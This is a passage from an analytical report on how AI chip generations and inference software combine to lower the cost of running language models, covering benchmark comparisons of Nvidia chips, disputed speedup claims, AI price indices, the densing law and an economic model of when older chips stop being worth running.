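The two-by-two table leaves out some of the largest recent gains, such as those from multi-token prediction. In this technique, extra parts of a model guess several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks all the guesses in one pass. The chip reads the weights once and may get several tokens instead of one. In one 4-bit configuration, this cut the cost of a million tokens by more than three quarters, from $0.251 to $0.057. Patel and colleagues found that it helped on every chip they tested, including Hopper. It helps less when a chip serves many users at once, because the arithmetic circuits then have little spare time to check guesses.

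OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also got steadily faster on both Hopper and Blackwell chips as vLLM, a popular serving program, went from version 0.11.2 to 0.13.0.

Newer chips sometimes gain nothing. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese page of test results, gives offline results for April 2026, and Nvidia also lists offline results for September 2026. Between the two, DeepSeek-R1 became 0.6 percent faster on an eight-chip B200 server. The best B200 result for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, fell by 2 percent, probably because a different company had set up the system.

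Four GB300 racks working together gained more, 8 percent under the offline rules and 30 percent under the server rules. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists the round's software gains as "up to 1.6x", but most of the results that can be matched show much smaller gains. So even within the Blackwell generation, owners of ordinary servers got almost none of that half-year's improvement on these tests.

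When a model is small enough for one chip and both chips run current software, the older one compares much better. Nvidia still tests the H100 on a group of image and video models, using software from July and August 2026. On the eleven models that also have B200 results, the B200 is 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast, with a median of 1.9. For example, it makes 2.07 pictures a second with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, while the H100 makes 0.98. These are Nvidia's own figures, which MLCommons doesn't check. Still, a factor of about two is consistent with the chips' rated speeds when both use numbers of the same length.

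### Why claims range from 5x to 100x

Comparisons of Blackwell with Hopper on large language models show much larger gains, but the figures are inconsistent. Nvidia has advertised a gain of up to 50x, and AMD has objected that the comparison involves different operating modes, meaning different choices of how fast to serve each user and how many users and chips to combine.

AMD's concern is reasonable in principle, because the mode can matter more than the chip. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested in August 2026, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Two identical systems, one running at each speed, would therefore differ about thirtyfold in output per chip.

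Some of Nvidia's marketing comparisons are open to this kind of criticism. *Speed Demon* reported that a GB200 rack had up to 30 times the output of an H200 system on Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has nine times as many chips (72 against eight), so the gain per chip was a little over threefold. A later claim of more than 5x per chip on the same model combined the effect of the newer chip with that of a different way of running the model. The GB200s processed prompts on one group of chips and wrote answers on another (disaggregated serving), while the H200s did both on the same chips. Nvidia estimates that this change and the move from a B200 server to a rack together added nearly 1.5x.

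The InferenceX comparison with the H100 avoids most of these problems. Patel and colleagues compared the chips at equal speeds per user, counted output per chip, and gave the H100 the same recent techniques: disaggregated serving, experts spread over many chips, and multi-token prediction. The Blackwell lead was still very large:

| Speed for each user | Blackwell's lead per chip | Blackwell's lead per dollar |
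|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens a second | about 15x (estimated) | 9.7x |
| 75 tokens a second | up to 55x | not given |
| 116 tokens a second | up to 100x | 65x |

The lead per dollar is smaller than the lead per chip because Blackwell systems cost more to own and run. At 116 tokens a second it is about two thirds as large, and the estimate in the first row assumes the same ratio.

AMD's objection therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, since a factor of 50 or more appears even when both chips serve users at the same speed. But AMD is right that the result depends on which speed is chosen. Every chip has a maximum speed at which it can serve a user, and near that speed it can serve only a few users at a time, so its total output falls towards zero. Suppose an old chip produces 1,000 tokens a second in total when it serves each user slowly and 20 when it serves each user quickly, while a new chip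 produces 5,000 and 2,000. The new chip leads by 5x at the slow speed. At the fast speed it leads by 100x, mainly because the old chip has reached its limit.

That seems to be what happens to the H100 at 116 tokens a second. Number formats explain only a small part of the gap, because the GB300's lead still reached 65x when both chips used 8-bit numbers. The 72-chip rack probably isn't the main cause either. At 60 tokens a second per user, a GB200 in a rack produces almost three times as much as an ordinary B200, but at 130 it has almost no advantage.

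The figure that applies depends on how fast customers want the model to run. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 served it at about 35 tokens a second. Near that speed, Blackwell's advantage per dollar is around tenfold. But some customers pay for more speed. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" that ran its model about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. An H100 is a poor choice for that kind of service, whatever software it runs.

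In 2024 Jensen Huang promised that Blackwell would run models up to 30 times as fast as Hopper. SemiAnalysis objected that he had compared a worst case for the older chip with a reasonable case for the new one, but two years later it concluded that he had promised too little. Both judgements can be correct, because 30x was too high for ordinary use and too low for very fast service.

### Vera Rubin's first results

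Nvidia's next generation shows the same pattern. Its Vera Rubin rack made its first appearance in MLPerf Inference v6.1 in September 2026, as a preview of a system that wasn't yet generally available. Nvidia advertises up to 3.7 times the output of a GB300 rack. Dividing the published totals by the number of chips gives the following:

| Test | GB300, output per chip | Rubin, output per chip | Rubin's lead | Lead per watt |
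|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 9,393 tokens/s | 16,435 tokens/s | 1.7x | 1.1x |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 7,042 tokens/s | 16,332 tokens/s | 2.3x | 1.4x |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 3,612 tokens/s | 9,066 tokens/s | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| Qwen3-VL, offline | 18.1 samples/s | 33.2 samples/s | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| Qwen3-VL, server | 16.8 queries/s | 32.3 queries/s | 1.9x | 1.2x |
| Qwen3-VL, interactive | 4.8 queries/s | 18.2 queries/s | 3.7x | 2.3x |

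Qwen3-VL is a Chinese model that interprets images as well as text. The last column uses the power ratings in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, which are 2,300 watts for a Rubin chip and 1,400 for a GB300. The chips' actual power draw may have differed.

Rubin's advantage grows as the time limits get tighter, and the advertised 3.7x comes from the tightest test. In tests that measure only total output, Rubin does about 1.8 times as much work as a GB300 and uses about 1.6 times as much power. The DeepSeek-R1 server figure slightly overstates Rubin's lead, because the GB300 result comes from four racks working together. Against the best single-rack GB300 result, 8,064 tokens a second in April, Rubin's lead is 2.0x.

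The best server result per chip rose 5.6-fold in a year, from 2,907 tokens a second in September 2025 to 16,332 a year later. New software on the GB300 multiplied the speed by 2.8, and the move to Rubin multiplied it by another 2.0, so better software on a chip people already owned brought a larger proportional gain than the next chip. MLCommons gives a similar total, 5.7x, and credits new chips, shorter number formats and better software together, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026).

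Rubin's lead will probably widen as programmers learn to use it, as the GB300's did. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that, for AI agents, Rubin produced more than ten times the GB300's output per watt on Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the same response speed, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. MLCommons hadn't yet confirmed that result. It is far above anything in the table, so it may again come from a mode in which the older chip is near its limit.

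### Porting software to older chips

Part of the gap between old and new chips exists only because nobody has written the code that would close it. Adapting a program to a different chip, known as porting, has traditionally required programmers who know both chips in detail. Several recent tools are meant to make porting require less work.

Nvidia itself is trying to let the same program run on several generations of chips with CUDA Tile. In ordinary CUDA, a programmer decides what each of thousands of threads should do and which matrix instructions to use, and those instructions change between generations. In CUDA Tile, the programmer describes operations on whole blocks, or tiles, of a matrix, and a compiler decides how to use the threads, memory and instructions on each chip.

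CUDA Tile could free software from dependence on particular chips, but it worked only on Blackwell when Nvidia released it in December 2025. In March 2026 Nvidia extended it to Ampere and to Ada, a 2022 design for graphics and smaller AI servers, and left Hopper for a later version. Hopper support may have taken longer because Hopper has its own matrix instructions, which Blackwell no longer supports.

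Leaving the details to a compiler, as Triton does, makes programs easier to write but sacrifices some speed. FlashAttention-4 runs up to 2.7x as fast as the Triton version, a larger gap than the B200's typical lead over the H100 on small image models. A portable program can therefore bring a new method to an older chip but lose much of the benefit.

TileRT, the program that runs a whole language model as one kernel, takes the opposite approach by specializing. With short texts and 8-bit numbers, it gave a single user 494 tokens a second on eight B200s. The most any ordinary program reached, on any chip, was 136. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai used TileRT to offer a fast service on chips they already had. But a change in how a model calculates attention can make much of the detailed planning behind TileRT useless. By the time SemiAnalysis published its results for Z.ai's GLM-5.1, it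 had dropped that model from its main tests as out of date.

AI agents that write code could reduce this labour. According to SemiAnalysis, they already speed up tuning when the general design of a kernel is known, but new kinds of optimization still need an expert's judgement. TileRT's developers are building a system called TileOPs to make the work easier to automate. It describes each operation in machine-readable form, including the chip's theoretical top speed for it. An agent can then generate a kernel, test it and measure how far it falls short of that limit. This is harder with very large kernels, because the usual measuring tools show how long each kernel takes but little about what happens inside it.

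The results so far don't isolate how much coding agents contribute to software gains. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that agents helped to tune kernels for the November 2026 round of MLPerf's training tests. On unchanged hardware, AMD's results improved by about 20 percent and Nvidia's by 20 to 85 percent, depending on the model. Human programmers worked on the same software, and companies achieved gains of this size before agents could write kernels well.

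AMD's experience suggests that programmers' time goes first to the newest chips. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its engineers nearly doubled the speed of DeepSeek-R1 on the MI355X, its latest chip. The older MI300X and MI325X improved much less. Disaggregated serving of DeepSeek worked only on the MI355X, perhaps because of unsolved software problems on the other two. AMD even seems to have lost some of its improvements for gpt-oss-120b on the MI325X when it moved from its private version of vLLM to the official one.

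A port also needs machines to test it on, which agents can't supply. In February 2026 the vLLM project had no AMD MI355X in its automatic tests, and Patel and colleagues estimated that it needed at least 20 more of each of AMD's three recent types of machine. Without regular tests, a change made for one chip can break or slow down the program on another, and nobody may notice for weeks.

### Whether cheaper porting weakens the tie

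Cheaper porting should raise the speed of older chips, but it may still increase the lead of newer ones. Suppose that software gets 80 percent of the possible speed from an old chip and 50 percent from a new one. Perfect tuning would make the old chip 1.25 times as fast and the new chip twice as fast, so the ratio of the new chip's speed to the old one's would grow by a factor of 1.6. Companies also have more reason to tune software for the chips they are buying now, since they will use those chips for longer. So at first they are likely to use agents mostly for the newest chips.

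The effect could reverse later. Once the software for a new chip is close to its limit, more tuning brings little, and cheap labour makes it worthwhile to improve software for older chips that programmers would otherwise ignore. Owners of those chips could also use agents to do this themselves instead of waiting for Nvidia or AMD.

Better code can't add circuits that an older chip lacks, however. A GB300 is rated about seven times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as an H100 is in 8-bit arithmetic. If software were equally good on both and arithmetic were the only limit, the GB300 would still be about 7x faster. That is close to the 5.2x to 9.7x in the DeepSeek-R1 server comparison, so porting the software perfectly would probably close only a small part of that gap. Porting could help more where an older chip has no working code for a technique, as with disaggregated serving on AMD's MI300X.

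## Whether chips and software together outpace Moore's law

If, in one year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for an AI result to a third and better chips increase the operations a dollar buys by half, the cost of that result falls about 4.5-fold. At almost any plausible rate of software progress, the combined gains far outpace Moore's law. Most price data are consistent with this, although one careful index shows prices falling only slightly faster than Moore's law would imply with a doubling every eighteen months.

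### The combined rate

Because yearly factors multiply, doubling rates add:

g(combined) = g(chips) × g(software)

1/T(combined) = 1/T(chips) + 1/T(software)

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, or 0.58 doublings. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that software gains for running finished models amount to a factor of 3 a year, or 1.58 doublings. Together these make 2.16 doublings a year, or one every 5.6 months, compared with 0.67 doublings a year under the eighteen-month version of Moore's law. Over three years, chips and software together would gain 89-fold, while Moore's law would give a fourfold gain.

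Chips alone improve by about 49 percent a year, close to the 59 percent that the eighteen-month version of Moore's law requires. Software has to add only 7 percent a year, since 1.59 ÷ 1.49 is about 1.07. If chips improve by 41 percent a year, roughly their rate at a fixed 16 bits, software has to add 12 percent. At the bottom of Epoch's confidence interval for chips, it has to add 17 percent. Even the slowest central estimate of algorithmic progress, for image recognition, is well above these figures, at about 70 percent a year.

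The next table repeats the calculation for low and high estimates of software progress, with chips at 1.49 throughout.

| Software estimate | What gets cheaper | Software alone | Chips and software | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | either | 1 | 1.5 | 21 months |
| Low end of Epoch's range | training | 2 | 3.0 | 7.6 months |
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | training | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 months |
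| Reaching a fixed test score | running | 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 months |
| Most capable models | training | 6 | 8.9 | 3.8 months |
| Epoch's best guess | training | 10 | 15 | 3.1 months |
| Catching up with earlier scores, median | training | 16 | 24 | 2.6 months |
| High end of Epoch's range | training | 50 | 75 | 1.9 months |
| Moore's law, eighteen-month version | | | 1.59 | 18 months |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from software. Chips account for about 27 percent of the doublings if software improves threefold a year, and 15 percent if it improves tenfold. If chips stopped improving, software improving threefold a year would still halve costs every 7.6 months.

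The rows for training and running measure different costs, and a developer can lower one by raising the other. For example, training a small model on more data costs more, but the finished model is cheaper to run. Multiplying a training estimate by a chip rate gives how fast the cost of creating a model falls, which may differ a lot from how fast the cost of using one falls.

### Why multiplying can give the wrong total

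The gain from shorter number formats is easy to count twice. Suppose that over two years a chip maker doubles the speed of its chips at 16 bits and doubles it again by adding an 8-bit format, while programmers cut the operations per answer to a quarter. If chips cost the same, the price of an answer falls by a factor of 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. A hardware analyst who rates each chip in its fastest format reports a gain of 4. A software analyst who divides this 16 by the chips' gain of 2 at a fixed 16 bits reports 8. Multiplying their results gives 32 instead of 16, because both analysts have counted the 8-bit format.

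Epoch's chip estimate avoids most of this problem because it multiplies speed by the number of bits, though the adjustment works less well for the GB300. Counting the GB300 at 16 bits lowers chip progress to about 40 percent a year and reduces the combined factor from 4.5 to 4.2, which lengthens the doubling time by only about a week.

Multiplying can also leave gains out. Chip ratings assume peak speed, and most estimates of algorithmic progress count operations, so neither includes better kernels or serving software. A formula for cost that includes them is

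cost of a result = operations needed ÷ (peak operations a dollar buys × share of the peak achieved)

If better kernels raise the share of a chip's peak speed that software uses from 30 to 45 percent, costs fall by a third, even if the chip's price and peak speed and the amount of computation required stay the same. The threefold estimate for running models includes such gains because Gundlach and colleagues derived it from prices, but the 2.7-fold estimate for predicting text does not include them.

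A third error arises when the size of the software gain depends on the chip. The general formula needs an interaction term:

G = c × s × I

Here G is the total gain, c is the gain from the new chip with old software, s is the gain from new software on the old chip, and I is whatever remains. If I is 1, plain multiplication is correct. A value above 1 means that the new software helps the new chip more, and a value below 1 means that the two gains overlap. As rates, with I as a yearly factor, the formula becomes

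1/T(combined) = 1/T(chips) + 1/T(software) + log₂ I

In the comparison of Hopper with the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1, the interaction I is the chip-tied gain, estimated at 1.85. Multiplying the chip and software gains without I would give a total gain of 7.8 instead of 14.5. Multiplying both gains at their largest, 9.7 for the chip with new software and 2.8 for the software on the new chip, would give 27 because it counts the interaction twice. Over the roughly three years between the H100 and the GB300, a factor of 1.85 adds about 0.3 doublings a year. This is noticeable but small compared with the differences between the software estimates in the table.

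Chip and software gains can also overlap. Suppose a chip needs 18 milliseconds to read a model's weights and 6 to do the arithmetic, and does both at once, so each token takes 18 milliseconds. Doubling the memory speed cuts this to 9. On the original chip, storing the weights in a quarter of the space cuts the reading time to 4.5 milliseconds, so the arithmetic becomes the limit and each token takes 6. Multiplying the separate gains of 2 and 3 would give a sixfold speedup, but with both changes the arithmetic still takes 6 milliseconds, so the real speedup is threefold and I is 0.5.

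Software innovations also overlap with each other, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablation experiments. An estimate of software progress built up from individual innovations may therefore be too high even before chip gains are included.

Chip and software gains also interact through scale. The same study's scaling experiments imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.4, where C is the computation used in training. A developer with a constant budget whose chips improve by a factor of 1.49 each year can therefore gain about 17 percent a year in measured algorithmic efficiency without changing the algorithm. This gain is counted as software progress, although better chips cause it.

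### What prices show

Prices provide a check that doesn't require separating chip gains from software gains. *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch report by Roodman with Luke Emberson (2026), tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes this as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. The ratio makes sense if it compares how often each price halves, which would mean that the price of computing halved every 19 or 20 months, close to the eighteen-month version of Moore's law. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing series stops in 2001 and that the AI figures from before 2023 are extrapolations.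 Epoch's rate for recent AI chips would give almost the same ratio, so the age of the computing data makes little difference.

The 13-fold rate is an average, and the decline in cost slows as each level of performance ages. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a newly reached level falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32 percent a quarter after two years (4.7-fold a year). The later rate is close to the 4.5-fold that chips and threefold software progress would produce together. The early rate may include a scarcity premium, which Roodman and Emberson suggest sellers can charge until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by type of test. Costs fell by 39 to 43 percent a quarter for games (about 7- to 9-fold a year) and by 50 to 52 percent a quarter for mathematics (about 16- to 19-fold a year).

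Gundlach, Lynch and their colleagues, who work at MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted an equation to the results:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + r × t

The score is on a stretched scale, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 55. r is the yearly change in the log of the cost when the score stays fixed. The 5- to 10-fold figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

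Difficulty also makes a large difference in this study. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost of reaching a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. These data are fairly good, covering 138 prices for 93 models. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, is much less certain because it uses only 21 prices.

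Reasoning models write so many tokens that an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. But newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled, and a price index based on tokens alone would have shown an increase even though the same result cost less.

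### An index that barely beats Moore's law

The studies above follow the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated how the whole price list has changed, in the way that statistical agencies adjust the price of computers for quality. Zhu, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from test scores, and fitted this equation:

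log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how the price changes when capability stays the same. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Under Moore's law, taken as a halving every eighteen months, the price would fall by 37 percent a year. Zhu's central estimate is only slightly faster than that, and the data are also consistent with a much slower decline.

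The fall came entirely from better models at similar prices. The average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, while better capability lowered the index by 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51. About half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Sellers seldom cut the prices of existing models, so an index that follows each model separately shows a fall of only 7 percent a year.

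The result also depends on which tests define capability. Ten tests link older and newer models on Zhu's scale, and the results on six of them looked as if some models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six hardly changed the models' ranking but did change the distances between them. This slowed the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.34 in natural logarithms, or a halving about every two years. With all ten tests, other ways of handling measurement error give rates of up to 0.89, or a halving every nine months.

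This is much slower than a 5- to 13-fold fall because Zhu counts every listed model equally, including expensive ones that few people may buy. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a similar index fell 7-fold a year, or about 21-fold when weighted by tokens sold. That subset is too small to correct the main index, but the difference suggests that buyers move towards cheaper models.

Choosing only the cheapest models doesn't close the gap by itself. Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. Several models already met both standards in January 2025, so much of the steep early decline had probably happened by then. This fits the slow 1.7-fold decline in the lowest band of the science test. Zhu's measure also excludes any savings from using fewer tokens.

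| What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, five tests | since 2023 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Cost of a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6–5.2 months |
| List price per token at fixed capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) | 16 months (9 to 76) |
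| Moore's law, eighteen-month version | | 1.59-fold | 18 months |

Price per completed task would be a better measure than price per token, but Zhu's data can't establish its trend. In logarithms, the price per task rises by 0.31 a year in the version starting in April 2025, rises by 0.79 in the one starting in September 2025, and falls by 0.48 in the one starting in March 2026. All three trends are statistically compatible with no change. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu first published a finding on this question in August 2026 and withdrew it in November.

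### Separating costs from profit margins

All these prices include the seller's profit margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If competition cuts a company's margin from 75 percent of revenue to 50 percent, its price halves without any technical progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes a more than tenfold drop in the price per token between April 2023 and March 2025 to both competition and greater efficiency.

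Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep these models' prices close to the cost of renting the chips. They treated the difference between the price declines for closed and open models as the effect of competition. They then divided the decline for open models by the improvement in hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year as their estimate of algorithmic progress. In one middle range of scores on the science test, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which looks more like competition than a technical discovery.

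Companies that host open models can also change their margins or sell at a loss, which weakens the method. The method also makes part of the earlier calculation circular. Multiplying the factor of 3 by the hardware rate gives back roughly the price decline of open models, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

If chips cut prices by a factor of about 1.4 and software by a factor of 3, together they cut prices by a factor of about 4.2. The full decline was 5- to 10-fold, which leaves a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4 to explain. On these figures, technical progress accounts for between 60 and 90 percent of the decline, measured in halvings of price, and competition for most of the rest.

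Shrinking margins alone can't explain a long decline. At Roodman's rate, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If sellers' margins fell from 90 percent to zero, which is an extreme assumption, prices would be ten times lower. Costs would still have to fall 220-fold, or 6-fold a year. Even if sellers went further and ended up charging only a tenth of their costs, those costs would have to fall 2.8-fold a year, well above the 1.59-fold a year of Moore's law.

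### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, combined software progress with Moore's law explicitly. They started from a model's capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need to match its performance. A model with 4 billion weights that matches a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3.

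Xiao and colleagues estimated effective size by first training small reference models with between 5 million and 0.8 billion weights. They used these to estimate how a model's errors decrease as it grows, and larger existing models to relate those errors to test scores. They could then work backwards to the size a reference model would need to match a given score. They applied this method to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then fitted a line to the highest density reached at each date. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3.

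The paper's main result is that the maximum density doubles every 3.3 months. Combined with chips whose computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, this means that the effective size of the largest model a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. Adding the two growth rates does give 88 days if 3.3 months is taken as 100 days and 2.1 years as 767. But a more precise version of the fit elsewhere in the paper has density doubling every 95 days, which would make the combined time about 85 days.

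Chips contribute very little to this result, shortening the doubling time only from 100 days to 88. The 2.1-year doubling time for chips refers to price-performance, although Xiao and colleagues call it Moore's law and sometimes compare chips of the same area instead of the same price. The size of the model a chip can run depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. If memory bandwidth is the limit, which doubled about every four years over the long run, the combined doubling time becomes 93 days.

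The larger doubts concern density itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of its growth to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Denser models are therefore cheaper to run partly because more was spent on training them. Density also counts weights rather than computation, so it ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future versions of the measure count the operations used to produce an answer.

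Xiao and colleagues also warn that developers can inflate scores by tuning their models to popular tests. Partly for this reason, the researchers left out models that had been further trained on instructions, but test-like material may also have entered the basic training data. The team has an interest in the result because it develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study and are promoted by Tsinghua University for their high density.

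*Densing Law of LLMs* treats capability as a single quantity, but factual recall seems to improve differently from reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports how well 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recalled facts. If density doubled every three and a half months for facts too, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. According to the same paper, density has risen on reasoning tests. A small new model may therefore match a large old one at solving problems but know far less.

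### Why capability trends need a different comparison

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than Moore's law, mostly because of increased spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and spending 3.5 times as much on chips that deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar gives 5.2 times the computation. Larger budgets therefore account for about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Moore's law describes what fits on one chip, so it should be compared with the computation that a fixed budget buys.

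Measures of what AI can do have a different problem, which is that they don't measure amounts of computing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR's figures from January 2026 show this time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

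A doubling of the time horizon doesn't measure any change in the cost of a fixed task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculates that frontier models complete tasks at their time horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't increased. If people cost $100 an hour, a model with a one-hour time horizon would do a one-hour task for about $3, and a model with a sixteen-hour time horizon would do a sixteen-hour task for about $48. The cost per task rises sixteenfold along with the time horizon, but the model stays as cheap relative to people as before.

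Rising spending also contributes to higher test scores. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running frontier models on the tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even though reaching a given score became cheaper. On the science test, scores improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost.

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is also hard to compare with Moore's law because it has no natural zero and therefore no meaningful doubling time. Adding 100 points to every model's score would keep the differences between models the same but change how long the top score takes to double. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and by 6 points a year among models that don't reason. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 points in September 2026. Epoch changed the method in November, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2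 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now lead. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful work. When Epoch gave the two leading models some of its own staff's tasks in November 2026, neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

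## How chip-tied software shortens a chip's economic life

The owner of an older chip has to sell its output at the same falling prices as everyone else. Whether the chip stays worth running depends on how much of the progress behind those prices it can use. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s as embodied technical change, meaning progress that arrives only in new equipment.

### Progress that arrives inside new machines

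In 1957 the economist Robert Solow described output with the formula y = zF(k, l), where k is the stock of equipment, l is labour and z is the state of technology. When z rises, machines of every age produce more. Three years later Solow himself objected that this assumption makes "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress", when many innovations have no effect until somebody buys new machines (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001).

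Solow's 1960 model therefore puts progress into the growth of the equipment stock:

yearly change in the stock = q × investment − wear

Here q is the amount of useful equipment that a dollar of investment buys. A rise in q benefits only later purchases, so a company has to keep investing to keep improving. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate that q grew about 4 percent a year in the United States after the Second World War, based on the falling price of equipment relative to consumer goods. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year.

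General software behaves like z, and better chips behave like q. Chip-tied software has features of both. It isn't part of the chip and may cost nothing to copy, but the owner of an older chip can use it only by buying the newer one, so for that owner it is embodied progress.

In Solow's 1960 model, a working machine's earnings shrink but never reach zero, so its owner never has a reason to retire it. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, added a yearly cost of keeping a computer in use, so a firm retires the computer once it earns less than that cost. He fitted the model to data on how computers lost value and estimated the yearly cost at 17 percent of the purchase price for mainframes and 15 percent for terminals. He found no sign of this kind of retirement for printers, which improved more slowly.

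### The retirement rule

A simplified version of this model gives a formula for how long an AI chip stays worth running. It uses three growth rates: g_h for chip price-performance, g_g for general software and g_k for chip-tied software. Each is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so if chip price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, g_h = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40.

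Suppose that anyone can buy as many new chips as they want, and that sellers compete until the price of output just covers the cost of producing it on the newest chips. All three gains then lower the price:

price of output = P₀ × e^(−(g_h + g_g + g_k)t)

Here t is the time in years. The old chip's circuits stay the same and it can't use the chip-tied software, so its output grows only through general software:

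output of the old chip = Q₀ × e^(g_g × t)

Its revenue is price times output. Multiplying the two removes g_g:

revenue = R₀ × e^(−(g_h + g_k)t)

R₀ is the initial revenue, P₀ × Q₀. If the chip costs C a year to run, its owner should switch it off when revenue has fallen to C, which happens after

T = ln(R₀ ÷ C) ÷ (g_h + g_k) years.

T is the chip's economic life, the time during which it earns more than it costs to run. The formula leaves out the purchase price because the owner has already paid it. It also leaves out general software, because if a better algorithm triples the output of every chip, the price of output falls to a third and each chip earns the same as before. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI therefore shortens a chip's economic life only to the extent that the fall comes from new chips and the software tied to them.

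Suppose that running a chip costs a fifth of its initial revenue. Its revenue can then fall by a factor of five, or 2.3 halvings, before the owner switches it off. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and there is no chip-tied software, revenue halves every 1.7 years and the chip lasts 4.0 years. If chip-tied software adds a further factor of 1.5 a year, revenue halves about every ten months and the chip lasts 2.0 years.

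Neither input is measured. If running a chip cost a tenth of its initial revenue, the chip would last 5.8 years without chip-tied software and 2.9 years with it. The factor of 1.5 a year is also probably too high to be sustained. Spreading the estimated chip-tied gain between Hopper and the GB300 over the three years that separate them gives a factor of about 1.23 a year, and at the original running cost the chip would then last 2.7 years.

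### Resale prices and the effect of surprise

The buyer of a used chip pays for the profit it has left to earn. The owner earns rent and pays the running costs out of it. The table applies this to the example, ignoring interest. It shows rents as percentages of the initial rent, and resale prices as percentages of what a new chip is worth without chip-tied software.

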